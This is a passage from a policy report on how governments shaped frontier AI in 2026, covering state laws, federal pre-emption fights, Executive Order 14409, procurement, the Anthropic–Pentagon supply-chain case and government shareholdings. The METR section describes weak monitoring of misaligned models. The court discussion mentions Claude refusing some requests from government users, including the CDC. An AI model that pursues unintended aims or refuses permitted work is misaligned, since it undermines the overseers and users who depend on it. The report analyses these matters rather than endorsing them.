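| What must they disclose? | A risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a statement of ownership | A public summary of training data; technical documents for officials on request |
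| When must they report incidents? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces? | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | The European Commission |
| What is the main penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 |

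### The fight over state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them. It had not done so for AI by December 2026, but the Trump administration had spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

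The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Its argument about the president is strong, because a president can't repeal a state statute by order. The commission has a stronger claim than the president, because a valid federal regulation can override a conflicting state law. But the commission would need authority from Congress to make such a regulation, and a policy statement is normally just an agency's view of the law.

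The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the law before any court could settle the dispute. The replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC said it removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since the legislature had amended the Act before. Still, a state that expects years of litigation has a reason to accept a weaker law even if it would probably win.

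The leading proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt state laws on AI model development for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

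As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE, though the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive. States could still protect children, set terms for their own purchases and regulate companies that use AI.

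In November, Trahan called instead for a federal "floor", which would leave stricter state laws in place and override weaker ones. If Congress required incident reports within seven days, for example, New York's 72-hour rule would survive but California's 15-day rule would not. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports but imposed smaller fines, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether such a law was "more protective".

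The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which probably improves the prospects for a floor. California legislators aren't waiting for one. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), they introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers on the first day of their new session in December, and the three-year ban could block some of them.

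### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Federal officials have had more influence over model releases than any state, with much less legal backing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing powerful models.

The agencies first had to develop classified benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask in advance whether its model will qualify. The order addresses cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that posed no cyber threat but could help someone make a biological weapon.

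If a model is covered, its developer can choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and officials then select those partners together. The aim is to give organisations such as power companies and banks time to fix their software before attackers can use the model against them. The order doesn't say how long the trusted partners should have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

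The order disclaims any power to create a mandatory licensing system, but this disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority. An agency with another legal power to stop a release could therefore still use it. The order also gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

The Congressional Research Service points out several weaknesses in a voluntary system. Developers might decline to take part, and a short review might miss important risks. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse meant to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Federal computer systems holding sensitive details about powerful models could also attract spies.

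### June 2026 and the unpublished framework

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. While they were unavailable, OpenAI agreed to limit its first release of GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved. Anthropic restored its models on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

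Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad, and sometimes before it shares them with foreigners inside the country. An AI company often can't tell which of its users are foreign, so an export rule may leave it little choice but to withdraw a model from everyone. The US Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in April 2025 for a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

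Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell exactly what the rules are now. The order called for a framework by 1 August, but the administration had not published one when Conner wrote in October. Conner notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

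OpenAI's decision was formally voluntary, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened the company. They may not have needed to, because if it refused, OpenAI could reasonably expect the same treatment Anthropic had received.

### The case for discretion and what it leaves out

The security case for this system is serious. Singer and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws. Once a capable model is public, attackers can start using it the same day. Officials acted within days, far faster than any legislature could. Publishing the benchmarks could also show foreign governments what American agencies consider dangerous, or help a developer train a model to appear weaker on those tests.

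These arguments justify speed and some secrecy about the tests, but they don't justify keeping the procedure itself secret. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal, without revealing any test questions.

Critics' objections concern notice, reasons and court review. A developer can ask officials about its own model, but the order doesn't entitle it to know how they treated a competitor's. Officials don't have to say publicly why they ask a company to hold a model back, so outsiders can't tell whether the reason is a real security concern, favouritism or an attempt to get a better price on a government contract. This discretion may also make regulatory capture more likely, because a company on good terms with officials could benefit when they delay a rival.

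Court review is weak for two reasons. If a company agrees to a government request, there may be no official decision to challenge. If the government uses export controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but litigation is slow, and the company might need the same officials' goodwill for its next release. Anthropic was able to contest its supply-chain risk designation partly because the Pentagon had made a formal decision under a procurement law.

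Customers were in an even worse position, because a hospital or small software company that relied on a withdrawn model had no obvious way to object. Voters could not see how officials had weighed these customers' losses against the danger.

### Putting release decisions into law

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. These bills would formalise federal influence to different degrees. The FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits, much like the state laws. OpenAI's blueprint would eventually require federal testing but leave the final decision with the developer. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would go much further by letting officials block a dangerous model.

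A statute that let officials block models would give the government more formal power than the executive order does, but developers might prefer it. A regulator would normally have to consult the public on its rules, explain its decisions and defend them in court, unless Congress exempted it, as it did for export controls. Any exemptions would matter as much as the powers, because a licensing law with classified standards and no appeal would do little more than make the existing practice permanent.

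A statute would also have to settle what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If a missed deadline meant automatic release, a company might benefit from overwhelming the regulator with documents. One compromise would be to let officials extend the deadline once if they gave written reasons, which a court could review quickly and, where necessary, in private.

### What compliance records show

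The frontier laws are too new to have much of a record, but an older law on a much narrower subject shows how transparency rules can fail. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

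The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it picks 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a very low ratio can comply and keep using it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures as job seekers would. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers may not mean that most employers broke the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report might be breaking the law, using a tool outside the definition or using no tool at all. The researchers called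 this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

The state comptroller's December 2025 audit examined the city's enforcement. The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had also received only two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline failed to reach the right place. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the tools were fair, since applicants rarely know why a computer rejected them and might not get through if they called.

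The main weakness of Local Law 144 was that employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them. SB 53 and RAISE are better in this respect because their coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are easier to check than how much a manager relied on a score. But they have a similar weakness in incident reporting, because usually only the developer knows that an incident happened.

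The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what frontier developers choose to publish. It uses 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall partly reflects harder indicators and the addition of new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

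Neither kind of count measures how much harm a law has prevented. IBM could publish everything about an unsafe model, and a company with a low score could be very careful in private. To find out whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, researchers would need to compare hiring before and after the audits, ideally also comparing it with hiring at similar employers outside the city. If California's incident totals rise in 2028, AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become better at reporting.

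Catastrophes are even harder to study because they are rare. Suppose a law cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through a decade without one would rise from 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked, even though halving the risk would be a major achievement.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

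A more direct approach is to let outsiders examine a developer's evidence about risk. In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

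METR saw some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the published report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have known it.

In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Using internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's findings.

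Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR enough access to reach unflattering conclusions, which METR was able to publish. A company with more to hide would have less reason to do the same. The audits that six companies promised the White House are also voluntary, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves.

SB 53 would not solve this problem. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security if they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. It doesn't expressly give any official the right to read the original, though the attorney general could probably obtain it in an investigation. The European Commission already has the power to demand documents and test a model itself, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside American companies.

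## How governments use their power as customers

A government that buys an AI system can set rules for it without passing a law. It writes conditions into the contract, tests the product against them and stops paying if the seller breaks them. Federal purchasing rules in the United States already cover matters that Congress has passed no law on, such as whether a chatbot's answers are politically neutral. Sellers can set conditions too, and in 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two of the company's conditions went to two federal courts.

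### How buying becomes governing

Suppose an agency wants an AI system to help its staff assess disability claims. Its specification can exclude products that can't explain each recommendation. Before it pays, the agency can test the system on old claims that experts have already decided and see where it goes wrong. The contract can give auditors access to the system's records and bar the seller from training its other products on claimants' medical files. It can require that a person make any decision to reject a claim. It can also let the agency cancel and leave with its data in a usable form, which makes the agency's threat to buy elsewhere credible.

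In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that turned many of these conditions into standing policy for federal agencies. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, keep monitoring it and give people a way to appeal. If the system falls short, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. M-25-22 covers purchasing. A seller needs the agency's explicit consent to train commercial AI on non-public government data, and contracts should make it practical to switch suppliers.

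A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" by requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A seller that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. People disagree about what counts as a neutral answer to a contested question, and under this rule the agency buying the model judges first. The rule could also affect people outside government, because training one model for everyone may be cheaper than training a separate one for officials.

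Congress told the OMB to issue guidance on AI but never voted on these terms. The two April memoranda replaced a pair that the Biden administration issued in 2024, so a change of president was enough to change the terms. The April memoranda also exempt national security systems, so many military purchases fall under the Pentagon's own rules.

### Cheap software and small buyers

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to agencies for $1 each per year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google charged agencies 47 cents. These deals gave taxpayers a bargain in the short run and gave the companies a chance to get federal staff used to their products before charging a normal price. An agency that pays $1 also can't pressure a supplier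 by withholding payment.

President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products provides some evidence of how dependent they had become. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the GSA suspended access to Anthropic's models immediately, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had Claude in its classified work, got six months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic and expected to finish that month. Building a model into complex systems therefore seems to create more dependence than a low price does. However, civilian agencies could get Claude through the GSA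 deal for only about six months before the order, and a longer cheap trial might have been harder to end.

City governments have less bargaining power than federal agencies and often less warning that they are about to acquire AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. Competitive bidding gives a city its best opportunity to ask about accuracy or bias. But the cities also acquired AI in other ways, including small purchases below the bidding threshold, free trials and new features in software they already used. If officials don't know they are acquiring AI, they can't attach conditions to it. A city can lose control of what it buys in this way, though the sample is too small to show how often that happens.

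### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Military users had more freedom than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick out a target and fire without a person deciding to. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

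In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it appears to.

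On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the dispute no longer concerned one company's terms. He met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

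Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

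Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump announced his ban in a social media post, and Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael that called the company "hostile". On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

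### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older law, section 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review its use.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
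|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Which court? | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. Michael's memo had warned of a possible back door into systems the military was already using, but Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government backed away from the argument. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

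Lin held that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She also held that the company had a right to respond before the government imposed the measures, and found that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising them in public. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law, FASCSA, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read FASCSA to cover the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, whatever their motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dictionary definitions the majority relied on, under which to manipulate is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control"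 and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". The majority thought the definition fitted because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude not to do certain things.

Anthropic's lack of remote access did not change the result, because the company still decides how each new version behaves. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also cited times when Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks government users requested, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that, according to press reports in the court record, this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

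FASCSA requires an agency to consider less intrusive measures before it excludes a supplier. The majority accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive. It also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March and rejected the company's response on 3 June, so in the majority's view an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

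Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read it in light of those words, as covering deliberate subversion by deception. Anthropic had done the opposite by writing its restrictions into a contract and defending them openly. She also reasoned that the next supplier would know it had to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

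Henderson's reading seems more natural. CCIA, a technology trade association that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the ruling confuses open licensing terms with hostile acts. On the majority's reading, a mapping company might pose a supply-chain risk if it forbade the military from using its maps to guide missiles and could enforce the ban. The agency would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's words when it considered the law also point to a narrower purpose. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when the older law already used "adversary".

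### Where the rulings conflict

Both rulings on the definition of a supply-chain risk could be correct, because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

Katsas thought the timeline ruled out retaliation, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the contract term.

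Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the timeline. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials first raised that possibility after newspapers had reported the dispute.

The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was excluded for its contract terms or its public statements, because the contract talks broke down in the same weeks that the argument became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, so officials apparently objected to both. The result may therefore depend on which side has the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without Anthropic's public statements, whereas Katsas required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion.

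Another disagreement is about how much testing can reveal. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before using it, and that the government never explained why this wasn't enough. Testing would probably catch a model that refused common military tasks, but it is less likely to catch one that refuses an unusual order in the middle of an operation, which was the majority's main worry.

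The past refusals are weak evidence of that danger. In the one incident Lin describes in detail, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to how Claude was used in the operation abroad.

The Pentagon's best argument is that military contracts don't cover every situation, and commanders can't stop to renegotiate them during an operation. This applies whether or not Anthropic is hostile. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Few commanders would want to rely on such a call. Thayer's organisation, the only one to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a supplier's power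 to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have avoided the risk by buying from another supplier. The company had stated its limits openly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch. Ending the contract would have given Hegseth full control over the Pentagon's own choice of model. The best justification for going further is that this would have left Claude in contractors' systems. But Hegseth could have told contractors to remove it from sensitive systems without barring them from all business with Anthropic.

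The broad ban Hegseth announced therefore went much further than the Pentagon's argument can justify. The narrower exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld is easier to defend. It protects the military from a supplier it doesn't trust, but it also gives officials a way to punish one that bargains too hard.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of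 the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. For now the FASCSA exclusion stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but also refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the standards in those laws and policies would still apply to its models even if the government later relaxed them.

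OpenAI also kept some technical control. It would run the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, operate its own safety systems and involve engineers with security clearances. After public criticism, the company and the Pentagon changed the contract within days. The new wording rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency need a separate agreement.

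Both companies said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI accepted the law as the starting point and relied on specific wording and its own safeguards to prevent abuse. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". He had a commercial and personal interest in that view, and outsiders can't easily judge it because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

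OpenAI's arrangement is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. Because OpenAI runs the model itself, it has more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had over the models it had handed to the Pentagon. If the ability to "deny" a function makes a company a risk, OpenAI was arguably the greater risk. The Pentagon evidently didn't think so, perhaps because OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" term. That supports Katsas's view that the dispute was about the contract, but it also suggests that technical risk was not the main concern.

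The government soon tried to make similar terms standard. In March 2026 the GSA proposed a clause for civilian AI contracts that would give agencies an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's system for any lawful purpose. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces rely on unless the government agrees first. This reduces the danger of a sudden shutdown, but it could also stop a company from quickly correcting a dangerous fault if officials are slow to give permission.

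### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir for finding and selecting targets. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, which was possible because the ban gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it.

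The cause of the strike is still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

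Amodei's answer is consistent with the court record, since Anthropic can't see how the military uses its models. For the same reason, the company can't say whether its product contributed to the deaths. Palantir may know what its software displayed, and the officers know what they approved, but the Pentagon holds most of the evidence and is investigating itself.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would probably not have applied if a person approved the target. Someone can approve a strike without the time or information to question it, especially when a system suggests hundreds of targets a day. A contract could address this more directly by requiring the military to record what the system recommended, how old the intelligence was and how long an officer spent checking the recommendation. Those records would help investigators after a disaster if someone outside the chain of command could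 read them.

### What state contracts did in China

In the American cases, a government tries to remove a supplier's limits. Economists have also studied the Chinese government's purchases of surveillance technology from companies that don't publicly resist. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of almost three million government contracts with data on more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after protests in their area.

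It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later protests, because places that buy surveillance technology differ from those that don't. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which local officials can't control and which affects how likely people are to protest. Good weather increased protests less in places that had bought more of the technology. This suggests that the purchases helped suppress unrest, although police in those places may also have changed their tactics in ways the data don't capture.

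The companies that won government contracts benefited too. They developed more software for both the state and private customers, and became more likely to export. Access to data seems to be part of the reason. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared companies contracted by police agencies that had many surveillance cameras with companies contracted by agencies that had few. The first group, which got access to more data, produced more commercial software afterwards.

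These studies cover facial recognition in one authoritarian country, so the size of the effects may not carry over to frontier models or to democracies, though the mechanism probably does in part. A government that gives a supplier valuable data helps decide which companies grow, and M-25-22's rule on training data limits that only where the agency withholds consent. In China that power served officials rather than citizens, because the systems officials bought made it harder for citizens to object to them as rulers.

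### The limits of control by contract

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. Anthropic refused to agree to two uses of AI, but the Pentagon could still seek the same uses from another company. Likewise, if the Pentagon promises not to use a model for domestic surveillance, that promise doesn't bind a police force that buys the model separately. A statute could bind the Pentagon, the police and the companies that supply them.

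Contracts are also often secret. The public learned what Anthropic and the Pentagon had said to each other mainly because Anthropic sued, which put their emails into the court record. Legislators can demand to see an agreement, but they first need to know that it contains something they should question. Citizens whose data a system processes usually have no right to see the contract and can't enforce it.

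Officials and companies can also change contract terms without a vote. Hegseth's January order changed what the Pentagon demands of every AI supplier, and OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms over a few days. Speed is useful when a contract turns out to have a dangerous gap, but a later official could remove the new wording just as quickly, and voters might never find out.

The Anthropic dispute shows that US officials are willing to use a supply-chain security law against an American company that rejects a contract term, and that at least one panel of judges will allow it. It doesn't show how well the threat would work on other companies, because Anthropic is an unusual supplier. It could pay for two lawsuits, and its stock market listing went ahead while part of the designation was in force. Lin's preliminary injunction in late March also blocked the broadest measures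 before they had their full effect.

Even so, Judge Lin wrote that more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and that one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. A smaller company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline. When suppliers give in, no court rules on the dispute, so counting them would require access to their negotiations and to contracts that are mostly secret.

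## Government shareholdings and publicly owned AI

A shareholding gives a government a claim on a company itself, while a contract gives it a say over the products it buys. By December 2026 the US government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A government's influence through a stake depends more on the terms of the shares than on how many it holds.

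### What a share gives its owner

A shareholder may receive part of the profits, vote on matters such as the choice of directors, appoint someone to the board, veto certain decisions, or see information that the public can't. Companies and investors can bargain over each of these rights separately, so a government can have some without the others.

If a government owns 5% of an AI company whose shares carry one vote each, it gets $500 million when the company pays out $10 billion in dividends. Its votes decide the outcome of a shareholder vote only if the side it supports has between 45% and 50% of all votes without them. Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model. They elect directors, who choose the executives who make that decision. If the government agrees to be a passive investor, it still collects the dividends but gives up this small influence.

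A golden share gives its holder special veto or appointment rights regardless of its size, and it may pay no dividends.

### Intel, US Steel and China's special shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. It paid with grants it had awarded Intel but not yet paid out, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The government got no board seat and no special access to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received warrants to buy up to another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its contract chipmaking business. Selling that business would therefore cost Intel's other shareholders money, but the government couldn't veto the sale.

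The government's stake in Intel was worth five times its purchase price by July 2026, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). The higher share price is good for taxpayers, but it is not evidence that the government has changed how Intel behaves.

The formal terms may understate the government's influence. Papers prepared for Intel's board, which came to light in a shareholder lawsuit, describe a Commerce Department lawyer telling the company's finance chief not to mistake the talks for a negotiation. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that the finance chief was also advised that "rejection will have consequences". Intel needed the grants, and the administration could help it find customers. The government had this leverage before it owned any shares, and would have had it without buying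 any.

The government's stake in US Steel has almost the opposite terms. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the Trump administration approved the sale in return for a golden share. The share pays nothing, but US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send jobs abroad, cut promised investment or, in many cases, close a plant. The government can also appoint one director. The power to consent belongs to Donald Trump or someone he names while he is president, then passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, with no role for Congress.

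The golden share seems to have changed at least one decision. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan within weeks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company's chief executive that the president would use the golden share to block the plan. The administration also sets steel tariffs, so the company had another reason to stay on good terms with it.

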